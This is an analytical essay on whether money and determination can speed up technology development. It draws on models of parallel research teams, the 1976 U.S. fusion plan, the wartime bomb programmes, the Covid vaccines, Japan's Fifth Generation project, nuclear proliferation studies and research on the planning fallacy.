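Trying several approaches at once is the method economists have studied most. In the search that led to nylon, DuPont synthesised 81 compounds in 1934 and took five into further experiments. It could afford to try so many because each early test was cheap. It is much more expensive to carry several approaches through to production, as the wartime atomic bomb programme did with four ways of making bomb material.

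Managers can also overlap stages, starting one before the results of an earlier one are in. Engineers who start building an aircraft's wings while still testing a scale model save the waiting time if the tests go well, but have to scrap the wings if the tests go badly. Overlapping therefore suits projects where the earlier stage's results rarely surprise the engineers.

An extreme version of this is to build a factory before anyone has proved the design, as governments paid companies to do for Covid vaccines. Suppose a design needs two years of tests and has a 60 percent chance of passing, and the factory takes two years to build and costs $300 million. An actor that waits for the tests needs four years. One that builds the factory during the tests needs only two, but has a 40 percent chance of ending up with a useless factory. The expected cost of saving two years is therefore $120 million.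 That may be too much for a company with thin margins but well worth it for a government in an emergency.

An actor can also hire people who have already done similar work. They bring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, and they know which mistakes to avoid. Hiring them can save an actor years, but it may set back the employer they leave. When two rivals bid for the same 50 specialists, the richer one gets closer to the technology, but the field may move no faster.

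### A model with parallel teams

A simple model shows how much time parallel work can save. Suppose a technology needs a breakthrough and then three years of serial steps, each of which must wait for the one before it, however many staff are added. A single team needs 12 years on average to make the breakthrough. This time is exponentially distributed, meaning the team's chance of success is the same every year, so after ten years without success it can still expect to need another 12.

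If n independent teams start together, the first breakthrough comes after 12/n years on average. The expected time to finish is then:

L = 3 + 12/n

The table also shows expected spending on the search, in team-years. The last column adds a set-up cost of two team-years per team for things like buildings, equipment and recruitment.

| Teams | Expected years to finish | Team-years of search | Team-years including set-up |
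|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 24 | 3.5 | 12 | 60 |

If there are no set-up costs, adding teams shortens the search without raising its total cost, because 12 teams working for one year cost the same as one team working for 12 years. Extra teams also make a very long wait less likely. One team has a 14 percent chance of still searching after 24 years, and with four teams the chance falls to that level after only six years.

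This is the most favourable case for parallel work, partly because the model lets every team stop as soon as one succeeds. Scherer's laboratory couldn't cancel an approach halfway through the year, so its costs rose even without set-up costs.

### What makes crash programmes dearer

Set-up costs alone bring back the trade-off. In the last column of the table, going from one team to four saves nine years but uses six more team-years. Going from four to 12 saves another two years and uses another 16 team-years.

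Duplicated work has a larger effect, because it also reduces the time saved. Suppose that six of each team's 12 years always go to groundwork, such as building instruments and learning the field, and only the other six depend on luck. Four teams would then finish in 10.5 years instead of six, and spend 30 team-years on groundwork and search instead of 12. Twelve teams would spend 78 team-years and finish only one year sooner than four. One team could do the groundwork and share it with the others, which would save money but no time.

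Teams that work at the same time also start without each other's results. A laboratory that tries ten approaches in turn may learn enough from the first three failures to pick a much better fourth, while one that starts all ten together will spend money on mistakes it could have avoided. Scherer considered some effects in the other direction, such as teams exchanging ideas or working harder because they have rivals, though he thought the benefit of rivalry peaked with relatively few competitors. Extra teams may also add little if they all share the same wrong assumption. Scherer noticed that parallel teams inside one organisation tend to follow the approach its senior scientists favour, and gave the Air Force's early attachment to heat sinks for missile re-entry as a glaring example.

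Finally, a large programme raises the price of what it buys. Suppose an actor employs ten specialists at $100,000 a year and has to offer $150,000 to attract ten more. The original ten will soon want the same, so the wage bill triples from $1 million to $3 million while the staff doubles. Training more specialists would relieve the shortage, but it takes years. AI agents rented by the hour may relieve it sooner for some kinds of research.

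### Work that money can't hurry

In the model, no number of teams brings the expected time below three years, because the serial steps take that long. With 12 teams, those steps make up three quarters of the expected time. Doubling the teams again would save only six months, while halving the serial steps would save a year and a half. A rich actor should therefore soon stop adding teams and look for ways to shorten the serial steps that follow the teams' work.

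Some of those steps depend on a physical process that takes a fixed time. Engineers who want to know how a metal behaves after five years inside a reactor may have to leave it there for five years, unless a harsher test can produce the same result sooner. Other steps take as long as they do because the actor wants to be sure of the result. Money doesn't remove these steps, but an actor with a strong enough motivation can shorten or skip them. A company may test a product for three years because customers could sue it, while a state at war might accept six months of tests.

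Adding people can even slow a project down. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which is now known as Brooks's law. In his example, three people have four months to do a job, and the first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, which leaves two people working. At the end of that month, seven person-months of work remain for five people to do in one month. They also have to redivide the job into five parts and lengthen the testing.

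Communication adds to the problem. If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, five people form ten pairs that must stay in agreement, and 50 people form 1,225. Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification, is about adding people late in a project whose parts depend on each other. It isn't an argument against using separate teams that start at the beginning and never need to coordinate.

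Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool described a more general limit, which they called "time compression diseconomies", in a 1989 article on why firms find it hard to catch up with competitors. A firm that spends steadily on research gains more know-how than one that spends at twice the rate for half as long, because people need time to absorb one result before they can think of the next experiment. Dierickx and Cool compared this to business students, who may not learn as much in one year as in two even if the school doubles everything except the time.

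Dierickx and Cool were writing about things a firm has to build for itself because it can't buy them. On their view, spending more won't let a rich latecomer learn in one year what a rival has learned in five. But if the latecomer can hire the rival's staff, license its designs or copy its product, much of the disadvantage disappears. This fits Mansfield's finding that Japanese firms were faster only when they used technology from outside.

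### The 1976 fusion plan

In the 1976 fusion plan, planners at the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration also estimated the total cost of each faster schedule from fiscal 1978 until a demonstration reactor began operating. They left out Level I, at which a reactor might never be built. The table gives their estimates in billions of 1978 dollars.

| Level | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Running the research | Building machines for alternative designs |
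|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | About 2005 | 16.2 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| III | 1998 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| IV | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| V | Around 1990 | 20.1 | 8.5 | 4.9 |

From Level II to Level IV, the faster programmes are slightly cheaper in total, mainly because they involve fewer years of research. Moving from Level IV to Level V adds $5.4 billion to the total and saves perhaps three or four years. More than half of the increase is for machines to test alternatives to the tokamak, the doughnut-shaped design that the planners thought most promising. The curve therefore has much the same shape as Peck and Scherer's, although the planners got it by adding up the costs of particular machines.

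Each machine in the plan would depend on results from earlier ones, so they would be built in sequence. At Level III, engineers would build a prototype between 1979 and 1985, an experimental power reactor between 1985 and 1991, and the demonstration reactor between 1991 and 1998. Even at Level V, the planners expected the work to take about 14 years.

Their estimates also allowed for luck. With Level III effort, the tokamak could lead to a demonstration reactor in 1995 if the physics and engineering went well, but only in 2005 if they went badly. That ten-year difference at a single level of effort compares with about 15 years between Level II and Level V. The planners added that an actor could get earlier dates for the same money by taking more risk and moving to the next machine with fewer demonstrated results.

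Actual spending soon fell far below any of these schedules. In 1978 dollars, Level III called for $755 million in fiscal 1982 and $746 million in fiscal 1990. Dean gives the actual budget for fiscal 1990 as $318 million, or roughly $165 million in 1978 dollars. That is less than a quarter of the Level III figure and slightly more than a quarter of the $613 million that Level II required.

The government did pay for one large machine in the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. The planners expected it to start in mid-1981, but it produced its first plasma in December 1982. By the mid-1990s, this reactor and a European one had shown that a tokamak could produce more than 10 million watts of fusion power, though only for a few seconds. According to Dean, the United States never built a major machine to follow it, and Congress had it shut down in 1997.

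Later target dates also assumed budgets that the government did not provide. In 1990, an advisory committee recommended 2025 as the date for a demonstration reactor, assuming that funding would reach $620 million by fiscal 1996. That was about two and a half times the $244 million that Congress provided. The $244 million was a 40 percent cut from the year before according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, though Dean's figures imply a cut of about a third. In 1999 a White House budget official told a fusion conference that his office saw fusion "as a science program and not an energy technology program", which made government funding for a fusion power station unlikely.

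The 1998 date and the assumptions behind it therefore remain untested. The Princeton reactor started about a year and a half late, a modest delay for a first machine of its kind. But the planners had listed 21 areas where a demonstration reactor would need progress. Four were mainly physics and 17 were mostly engineering, including handling radioactive fuel, finding materials that could survive in the reactor, and maintaining the plant. The larger machines would have tested most of these properly. Nobody built them on the plan's schedule, so its record can't show whether six or seven years was enough for each machine, or whether the next one would have worked.

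## What determined programmes achieved, and where they failed

Unlike the faster fusion schedules, some crash programmes were funded. The wartime race for an atomic bomb is an especially useful case because scientists in Britain, Germany and the United States started with nearly the same physics but reached very different views of how far off the weapon was.

### Three countries and the same physics

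In the winter of 1938–39, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split. Within a year and a half, according to the historian Mark Walker, physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible and that one form of the metal, uranium-235, would split easily. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and nobody had separated it on a large scale.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought this put a bomb out of reach. In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, an interview recorded in 1996, Edward Teller remembered Bohr telling a group of physicists in 1939 that they could not get the material "unless you wanted to turn the whole country into a factory". Teller was speaking 57 years later, so the wording may be off. If Teller had it right, Bohr's forecast was conditional. Bohr thought the laws of nature allowed a bomb, but that building one would take an effort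 no country was likely to make.

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than most physicists had assumed. They admitted that they knew too little about large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably, but called it "certainly not prohibitive". They thought separating enough material would take several months at best. They also warned that a German separation plant might be too small to attract attention.

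The British government set up the MAUD Committee to examine the idea of an atomic bomb. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was practicable and that it expected one could be ready by the end of 1943 (MAUD Committee, 1941). Britain sent the report to Washington, where it significantly influenced the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

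The first bomb was ready in July 1945, four years after the report instead of two and a half. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, the American programme, at about 125,000. Some 485,000 people worked on it in all, or about one American in 250. The separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous, and by the end of the war they were using close to 1 percent of all the electricity generated in the United States. Frisch and Peierls had judged the scale of the work much less accurately than Bohr, but they were right that a country could do it in time to affect the war.

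### Why Germany did not make the attempt

In Germany, a few dozen scientists worked on uranium from 1939. Late in 1941 the army decided that their research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent of the physicists, met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and expressed doubts about a bomb. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Germany then abandoned the idea. Research on a reactor continued.

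Lack of money is only part of the explanation. Popp and colleagues compare the Manhattan Project, which cost about 2 billion dollars, with Germany's V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks and in their view placed a similar burden on a smaller economy. German nuclear research received around 10 million marks, 0.5 percent of the rocket's cost. Germany could therefore afford one project of roughly this size and chose the rocket.

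The uranium bomb, however, took two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and manpower, and Popp and colleagues think it was entirely beyond Germany's means. They think a plutonium bomb, which used an artificial element made in reactors, had a small chance of being ready in 1944, but only if Germany had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940. Heisenberg met Speer two years after that date.

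Historians still disagree about how well the German scientists understood the problem. Walker (1990) argued in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the team "knew what it was doing". Popp and colleagues reply that the Germans never worked out how a bomb would function, which Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days, and that nobody in government asked them to. The best evidence is the secret recordings the British made of ten German scientists held at Farm Hall, an English country house, in 1945. Walker describes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* how Heisenberg at first dismissed the news of Hiroshima as the work of "some dilettante". He was confused about how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and his improved calculation a week later was still inaccurate.

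Walker attributes much of this confusion to a lack of information and hurt pride. He may be right, but a physicist who had already done the calculation carefully would hardly have needed a week, so Popp and colleagues seem to have the better case on this point. The dispute matters less for the decision than one might expect. Walker notes that Heisenberg had told German leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium would be explosives "of utterly unimaginable effect". They therefore knew a bomb was possible in principle, but they had no reason to think they would get one in time.

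The German scientists' accounts of their own motives are hard to trust. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed at Farm Hall that they had failed because they had not wanted to succeed, which his colleague Erich Bagge called absurd. Heisenberg's remark that they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men in the spring of 1942 is more believable, since it doesn't flatter him. HistoryNet quotes his later claim that the physicists had a wonderful excuse, because they could always say that a bomb was at least three or four years away. That estimate was fair, since the Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start in August 1942, after three years of preliminary research that a better-organised effort could probably have shortened.

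Almost the same estimate therefore led to opposite decisions. A country that fears its enemy will get a weapon first has reason to make a huge effort, even if the weapon is three years away. Germany had little reason to, because until late 1941 it expected to win within a year, and after that it needed new weapons immediately. Frisch and Peierls wrote that if Britain waited until Germany had a bomb, it would be too late to start. Walker finds it difficult to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of a German project.

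Britain had both the technical insight and the fear, but it couldn't spare the factories and workers during the war, so its scientists went to work in America. Britain's own project began in 1946 and took six years. Germany lacked both the insight and the fear, though the lack of fear probably mattered more. Walker judges that American and German results were comparable until the summer of 1942. The United States pulled ahead when its government began building factories and Germany's did not.

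### A vaccine in eleven months

A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop. Before 2020 the quickest was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech on 2 December, less than eleven months later.

Public money saved time mainly by removing the gaps between stages. A company normally finishes one round of trials, studies the results and decides whether to pay for the next, and it leaves large-scale manufacturing until last. In 2020 the American government committed more than $10 billion to Operation Warp Speed, which backed six vaccines and paid for production to start during the trials. Pfizer turned down development money, but the government promised to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if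 regulators authorised its vaccine, which removed much of the risk that the company would find no buyers.

The main trials were at least as large as usual, and Pfizer's had about 44,000 volunteers. Such a trial has to run until enough people catch the disease to show whether the vaccine prevents it. Because Covid was spreading so fast, Pfizer had the 170 cases it used in its final analysis within four months. No budget could have produced that many cases as quickly for a rare disease. Regulators also saved time by reviewing results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

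Much of the science predated the pandemic. After outbreaks of two related viruses, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, researchers had worked out which protein a vaccine should target and how to hold it in the right shape. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, so that the immune system would tolerate it better. Other groups had spent years developing the fatty particles that carry it into cells. This work let Moderna, another American company, settle the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the sequence. The distance was eleven months from the decision to make a Covid vaccine, but 15 years from Karikó and Weissman's result.

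The search for an HIV vaccine shows that a determined, well-funded effort can fail when the science isn't there. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments badly wanted one and spent billions on research, but four decades later no vaccine had been licensed, largely because the virus mutates quickly and hides inside the body's own cells.

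Results varied a lot even among the six vaccines in Warp Speed. American regulators authorised two by the end of 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in July 2022. They never authorised the other two, from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi with GSK, though other countries did. A government that backed only one vaccine could easily have chosen a slower one.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge, translate, and hold a conversation in ordinary language. The ministry spent about $400 million and brought together researchers from the country's leading computer companies. By 1992 the researchers had built working prototypes of a new kind of parallel computer, but these fell far short of the original aims and the companies had little use for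 them. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The project had staked nearly everything on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows. This worked for narrow problems, but nobody knew how to write down the enormous amount people know about the world. The project's specialised hardware also had to compete with ordinary processors, which were improving so quickly that a machine designed to be faster could lose its lead before it was finished. More teams would hardly have helped, because they would all have assumed that the favoured approach was right, an assumption Scherer warned about when teams work in parallel.

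Computers that converse and translate well arrived about thirty years later, through neural networks trained on huge quantities of text. Japan could have put some of its money into neural networks in 1982 as a sensible hedge, but that would hardly have brought the goal within ten years. The technology the ministry had picked was a long way off for everyone, because the computers of the time were far too slow and there was much less digital text.

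The project had a large effect abroad. The United States and Britain started big computing programmes, partly because they feared Japan would dominate the industry. As with the German bomb, rivals responded to what they thought the project might achieve, which was much more than it achieved.

### Why later nuclear projects took longer

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects took longer than earlier ones, even though the first countries had shown that a bomb worked and much of the science had become public. He studied 17 projects that began with a definite decision to get a bomb, and measured each from that decision to its first successful test, its first usable weapon or its abandonment.

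| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded | Average time for the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1960s | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970 to 2010 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

The second average comes from three very different cases. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. It also leaves out the time spent on projects that failed. Counting every duration in Hymans's chart, including the 26 years Iran had spent by then without a bomb, the later group worked for about 159 years and had three successes, or one every 53 years. The early group had one success for every seven or eight years of work. This calculation crudely treats a year of work in Libya as equivalent to one in Pakistan, but it shows that the average for the successes greatly understates the slowdown.

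A lack of money doesn't explain the failures. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans quotes George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, as saying that anyone with $100 million could now be their "own nuclear power", but Iraq spent about ten times that in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. On average, the countries that failed were considerably richer per person when they started than those that succeeded. Hymans also doesn't give the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 most of the credit for the slowdown in proliferation, because its inspections were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown began long before then.

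He attributes this to management, arguing that nuclear projects go well when leaders give scientists ample resources and let them control their own work. Governments with strong, rule-bound institutions tend to do this. Where power depends on personal loyalty to a ruler, leaders tend to meddle in technical decisions and promote flatterers. Most of the early projects were in countries with strong, rule-bound institutions, and most of the later ones were not.

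China and Iraq are his main examples. China was poor and isolated in the 1950s, but General Nie Rongzhen, who ran its bomb project, protected his scientists from political interference and liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." China tested a bomb after nine years. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the programme in 1987. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Hibbs's (2013) review of the book, describes how Kamel abruptly changed the technical approach, frightened the scientists with impossible deadlines and relied on black-market suppliers. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kamel launched a crash programme to build a single bomb, which made almost no progress.

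If Hymans is right, strong motivation can increase the distance. He expects that the more a ruler of this kind wants the bomb, the more the ruler will interfere with the people trying to build it. Rulers who lack expertise are also easy to fool. Juan Perón of Argentina distrusted his country's scientists and put his faith in an Austrian, Ronald Richter, whose supposed nuclear secrets were fraudulent.

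Two reviewers raised objections to Hymans's argument in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union had the second-fastest project, although its government was far from rule-bound. He also thought Hymans had dismissed motivation too quickly, since it is hard to explain the speed of the Manhattan Project without the war. Gaurav Kampani noted that Saddam had largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they had made little progress. He also blamed Iraq's shortage of skilled people and its weak industry, and asked why the same government had succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

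Hymans replied that institutions only create tendencies, which an exceptional manager such as Nie can overcome. On motivation, he said that he had counted only governments seriously committed to a bomb, and that Mao's enthusiasm had both helped and harmed the Chinese project. These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test, because a well-run project in a badly run country no longer counts against it. Kampani's comparison with Iraq's other weapons is harder to answer. It suggests that bad management does most damage to projects already near the limit of what a country's industry can do. Military action also contributed to some of the failures. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and the 1991 Gulf War halted Iraq's project.

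### Countries that could and did not

Hymans counted only governments that had decided to build a bomb. Many others have had nuclear latency, meaning they had the expertise, equipment and staff to build one fairly quickly but had not decided to. Japan is the usual example.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied 21 national programmes to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed the machine independently, and many of them, including Italy and Sweden, never made a weapon. Kemp thought most were satisfied to have the option and valued good relations with countries such as the United States more than a bomb.

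Kemp counted countries that mastered one technology, while Hymans counted finished weapons, which explains the apparent contradiction between them. Kemp agreed that running a research programme remains difficult, but he thought this difficulty had stopped only Libya and possibly Iraq.

Latency also affects how to interpret the slowdown, because after 1970 the countries best able to build a bomb quickly mostly chose not to. The attempts came disproportionately from less able countries, so their average length is a poor guide to how long Japan or Sweden would have needed. Michael Chase, another reviewer in the roundtable, concluded from this that the United States should take care to reassure allies such as Japan and South Korea, because they might succeed fairly quickly if they ever tried.

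### A design is not a weapon

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out how hard it would be for a country starting from nothing to design one. It hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified information. Three took part in all, because one left and was replaced. They finished in April 1967 after three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be next to get the bomb.

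The three physicists didn't have to produce any nuclear material, build anything or test it, which is where most of the effort goes, so their work doesn't prove that a few clever graduates could make an atomic bomb, as people sometimes claim. Based on Popp and colleagues' figures, the plants that made the material at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State, accounted for about four fifths of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion cost. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb would work, which nobody had known for certain in 1940, and they had twenty more years of published physics to draw on.

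The experiment does show that secrecy about design offers little protection against a country with competent physicists. Such a country could have had a credible design within about three years and still been decades from a weapon, or never have built one. Any estimate of distance therefore needs a stated end point, such as a credible design or a working weapon.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Nth Country physicists could get what they needed from books and calculation. Other work depends much more on tacit knowledge, as the case of Aum Shinrikyo shows. This Japanese cult killed people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried for several years to make biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, these efforts harmed nobody.

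For a private group, Aum Shinrikyo was rich and very determined. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, owned about two dozen properties and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leader had come to believe that the cult should bring about the apocalypse. His inner circle had already committed murder and kept going after repeated failures.

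For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's team interviewed key members of the cult, some on death row, to learn what had gone wrong. The head of the biological programme had trained in veterinary medicine and done doctoral research on viruses, but he lacked practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said when the study came out that the work requires "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a trained chemist could get much further by following written instructions, which may help explain why the cult's chemical programme did better.

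The cult was also badly organised. It pursued giant mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes alongside more realistic projects, and its leader set priorities on a whim. It began large-scale production without evidence that its product was harmful. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the others feared a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, concludes that if the cult had solved any one of its problems, several others would probably still have stopped it.

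Secrecy made the cult's money less useful. A government short of bacteriologists can hire some, send students abroad or ask an ally, but the cult could not recruit openly for this work and avoided ordinary suppliers for fear of being traced by the police. A state with the same budget would have had a much shorter path. But this was a single and very strange group, and part of the evidence comes from what prisoners remembered many years later. Bleek warns that a future group might be less inept.

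### The programmes people forget

When people argue that enough money and will can produce a technology quickly, they usually mention the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings and the Covid vaccines. All three became famous partly because they succeeded. Suppose governments start 100 crash programmes and 20 succeed. If historians write popular books about 90 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, readers will hear of 18 successes and 8 failures, and may conclude that crash programmes work about 70 percent of the time.

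A fair sample would have to include every programme from the moment an actor decided to start it, whatever its outcome. Researchers would need each programme's budget, target date and the state of the science at the start, and they would have to count the years spent on abandoned projects. Secret programmes would be hard to find, especially those that failed early and left few records.

Even a complete list of programmes would not show how much time the money saved. Governments are more likely to start a crash programme when their scientists say that success is close, as the MAUD Committee did in 1941, so some of these technologies would have come soon anyway. To separate the effect of effort from that of good timing, researchers would also need cases where the science was about equally advanced but nobody was in a hurry. Such cases are hard to identify because people rarely record how close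 they are to something they aren't trying to build.

For nuclear weapons, Hymans's 17 projects come closest to a fair sample, since he includes failures and measures time from the decision to build a bomb. He warns that all such lists are unreliable, partly because governments still keep much of the history secret, but adds that other lists show the same trends. Failures are easily left out, as Yugoslavia's was. President Tito ordered his officials to build a bomb in 1974, but the dataset Hymans started from classed the project as mere exploration, apparently because it never amounted to anything, and Hymans had to restore it. Nobody seems to have compiled a similar list for crash programmes in general, in which the Fifth Generation project would count for as much as the Manhattan Project.

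## How wishes and position bias estimates of distance

People who estimate how long a programme will take often work on it, pay for it or fear its result. A strong wish for a technology can bring it closer by making an actor try harder, but it can also make the actor believe it is closer when nothing about the work has changed. These effects look alike to an outsider, because in both cases the keenest actors give the earliest dates.

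In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, MacDonald (1995) found both effects in one experiment. Students solved two timed sets of anagrams and then predicted how long a third would take. MacDonald offered some of them a prize for finishing quickly. These students predicted shorter times than the rest and also finished sooner, so their optimism was partly justified. But they were more likely to discount their earlier times and assume they would improve.

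### Wanting a thing and seeing it as near

In *Wishful Seeing* (2010), the psychologists Emily Balcetis and David Dunning report five experiments on whether people see the things they want as physically closer. In one, 90 undergraduates estimated the distance to a bottle of water (Gold 2010, *Things we want appear nearer, study shows*). Thirsty students estimated 25 inches on average, and students who had drunk their fill estimated 28. In another, according to Scientific American, people threw a beanbag at a gift card. Throws at a card worth $25 landed nine inches short on average, while throws at a worthless card landed an inch too far.

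The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that many such results may instead reflect what participants think the experimenter wants to hear, or a change in judgment rather than in vision. Even if Balcetis and Dunning are right, judgments of physical distance are weak evidence about technology forecasts, because someone glancing at a bottle makes a quick guess about an object in plain view, while a forecaster can spend weeks on records and calculations. The effect on estimates of the distance to the water bottle was also modest. If a wish shortened forecasts by the same 11 percent, a technology 20 years away would seem about 18 years away.

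### The planning fallacy

Research on planning is more relevant because it deals with how long work takes. People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

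Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. Excluding four who still hadn't finished two terms later, the students predicted 34 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their best estimate. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and only about half finished even by then.

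These predictions were still quite informative. Students who expected to take longer than their classmates usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A reader who knew that the group tended to take about 60 percent longer than predicted could have corrected the estimates fairly well.

When students in another of the experiments thought aloud about a coming assignment, 71 percent of their remarks were about how they would do it and only 3 percent were about what might go wrong. Reminding students how late they had finished earlier work made little difference. The average bias disappeared only when they also had to explain how the same delay could happen again. Even then, their individual predictions were no more accurate, because some students became too pessimistic while others stayed too optimistic.

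Outsiders made the opposite mistake. Buehler and his co-authors gave 123 other students information about people who had a one-hour computer assignment to complete within a week or two. On average, the people with the assignment predicted they would finish in 5.5 days, the outsiders predicted 8.5, and the actual time was 6.8. The outsiders thought more about past delays and possible obstacles, but they were no more accurate. So outsiders' predicted dates for a technology aren't necessarily better than those of the people building it.

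The basic finding is well supported. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, cites studies that found it in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work. It is less clear how much wishes cause the fallacy, since people can also underestimate a task by not imagining interruptions. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) cite evidence that incentives make the fallacy worse, including a study in which people expecting a tax refund were more optimistic about how soon they would finish. They also reported that students overcame it by listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce this.

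Wishful belief can increase the real distance. *Motivated Procrastination* describes a four-week experiment in which people had to complete a tedious task of unknown length. Those who could more easily believe what they wanted became more optimistic about how much work remained, so they put more of it off. An actor that thinks a technology is nearly finished may likewise delay hiring people or building a factory.

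### Predictions and probabilities

People tend to expect what they want. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters thought he would win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters thought Hoover would. But this pattern doesn't prove that wishes shape beliefs, because some voters may have come to prefer the candidate they expected to win, and the same news could have produced both the preference and the expectation.

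Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed only experiments in which researchers had varied what people wanted. They also left out outcomes that people could influence, pointing out that a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and is right to expect a better result.

Most of the experiments were games of chance. People learned how many cards in a pack were marked, then said whether they expected to draw a marked one. Drawing one sometimes won them money or points and sometimes lost them money or points. Across 12 groups, wanting a marked card multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 2.26, enough to raise the share saying yes from 40 to 60 percent. When researchers asked for a likelihood instead, the effect disappeared, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations across nine groups.

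For more realistic events, such as other people's contests, wishes did shift how likely people thought an outcome was, but only by about 0.2 standard deviations. In two experiments with a dart game, people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In a quiz experiment, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy subjects and too pessimistic on hard ones. Someone who strongly wants a technology could therefore still be too pessimistic about it if the work looks difficult.

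The card games had a weakness, because players already knew the odds and could repeat them. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues used real sport instead. They led people to favour one side, showed them most of a close basketball game or endurance race, and then asked either who would win or who was more likely to win. People favoured their own side more when asked who would win, although both questions offered the same two answers. Park and her colleagues think people treat a request for a prediction as an invitation to offer a hunch. They also mention a study of petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed even though they put its chances below 30 percent.

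Practice may not reduce wishful thinking much. Massey and his co-authors (2011) followed American football fans through a season and found them as optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. Technology forecasters get far less practice than football fans, because they may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Asking them for the probability of success by several years, rather than for one date, should at least make them rely less on hunches.

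### Too late instead of too early

Wilbur Wright wanted to fly. In the summer of 1901 he and his brother Orville tested a new glider that produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and on the way home he told Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. They made the first powered flights on 17 December 1903, 28 months after that prediction. In a speech in 1908 Wilbur said that the mistake had made him distrust himself and avoid all predictions.

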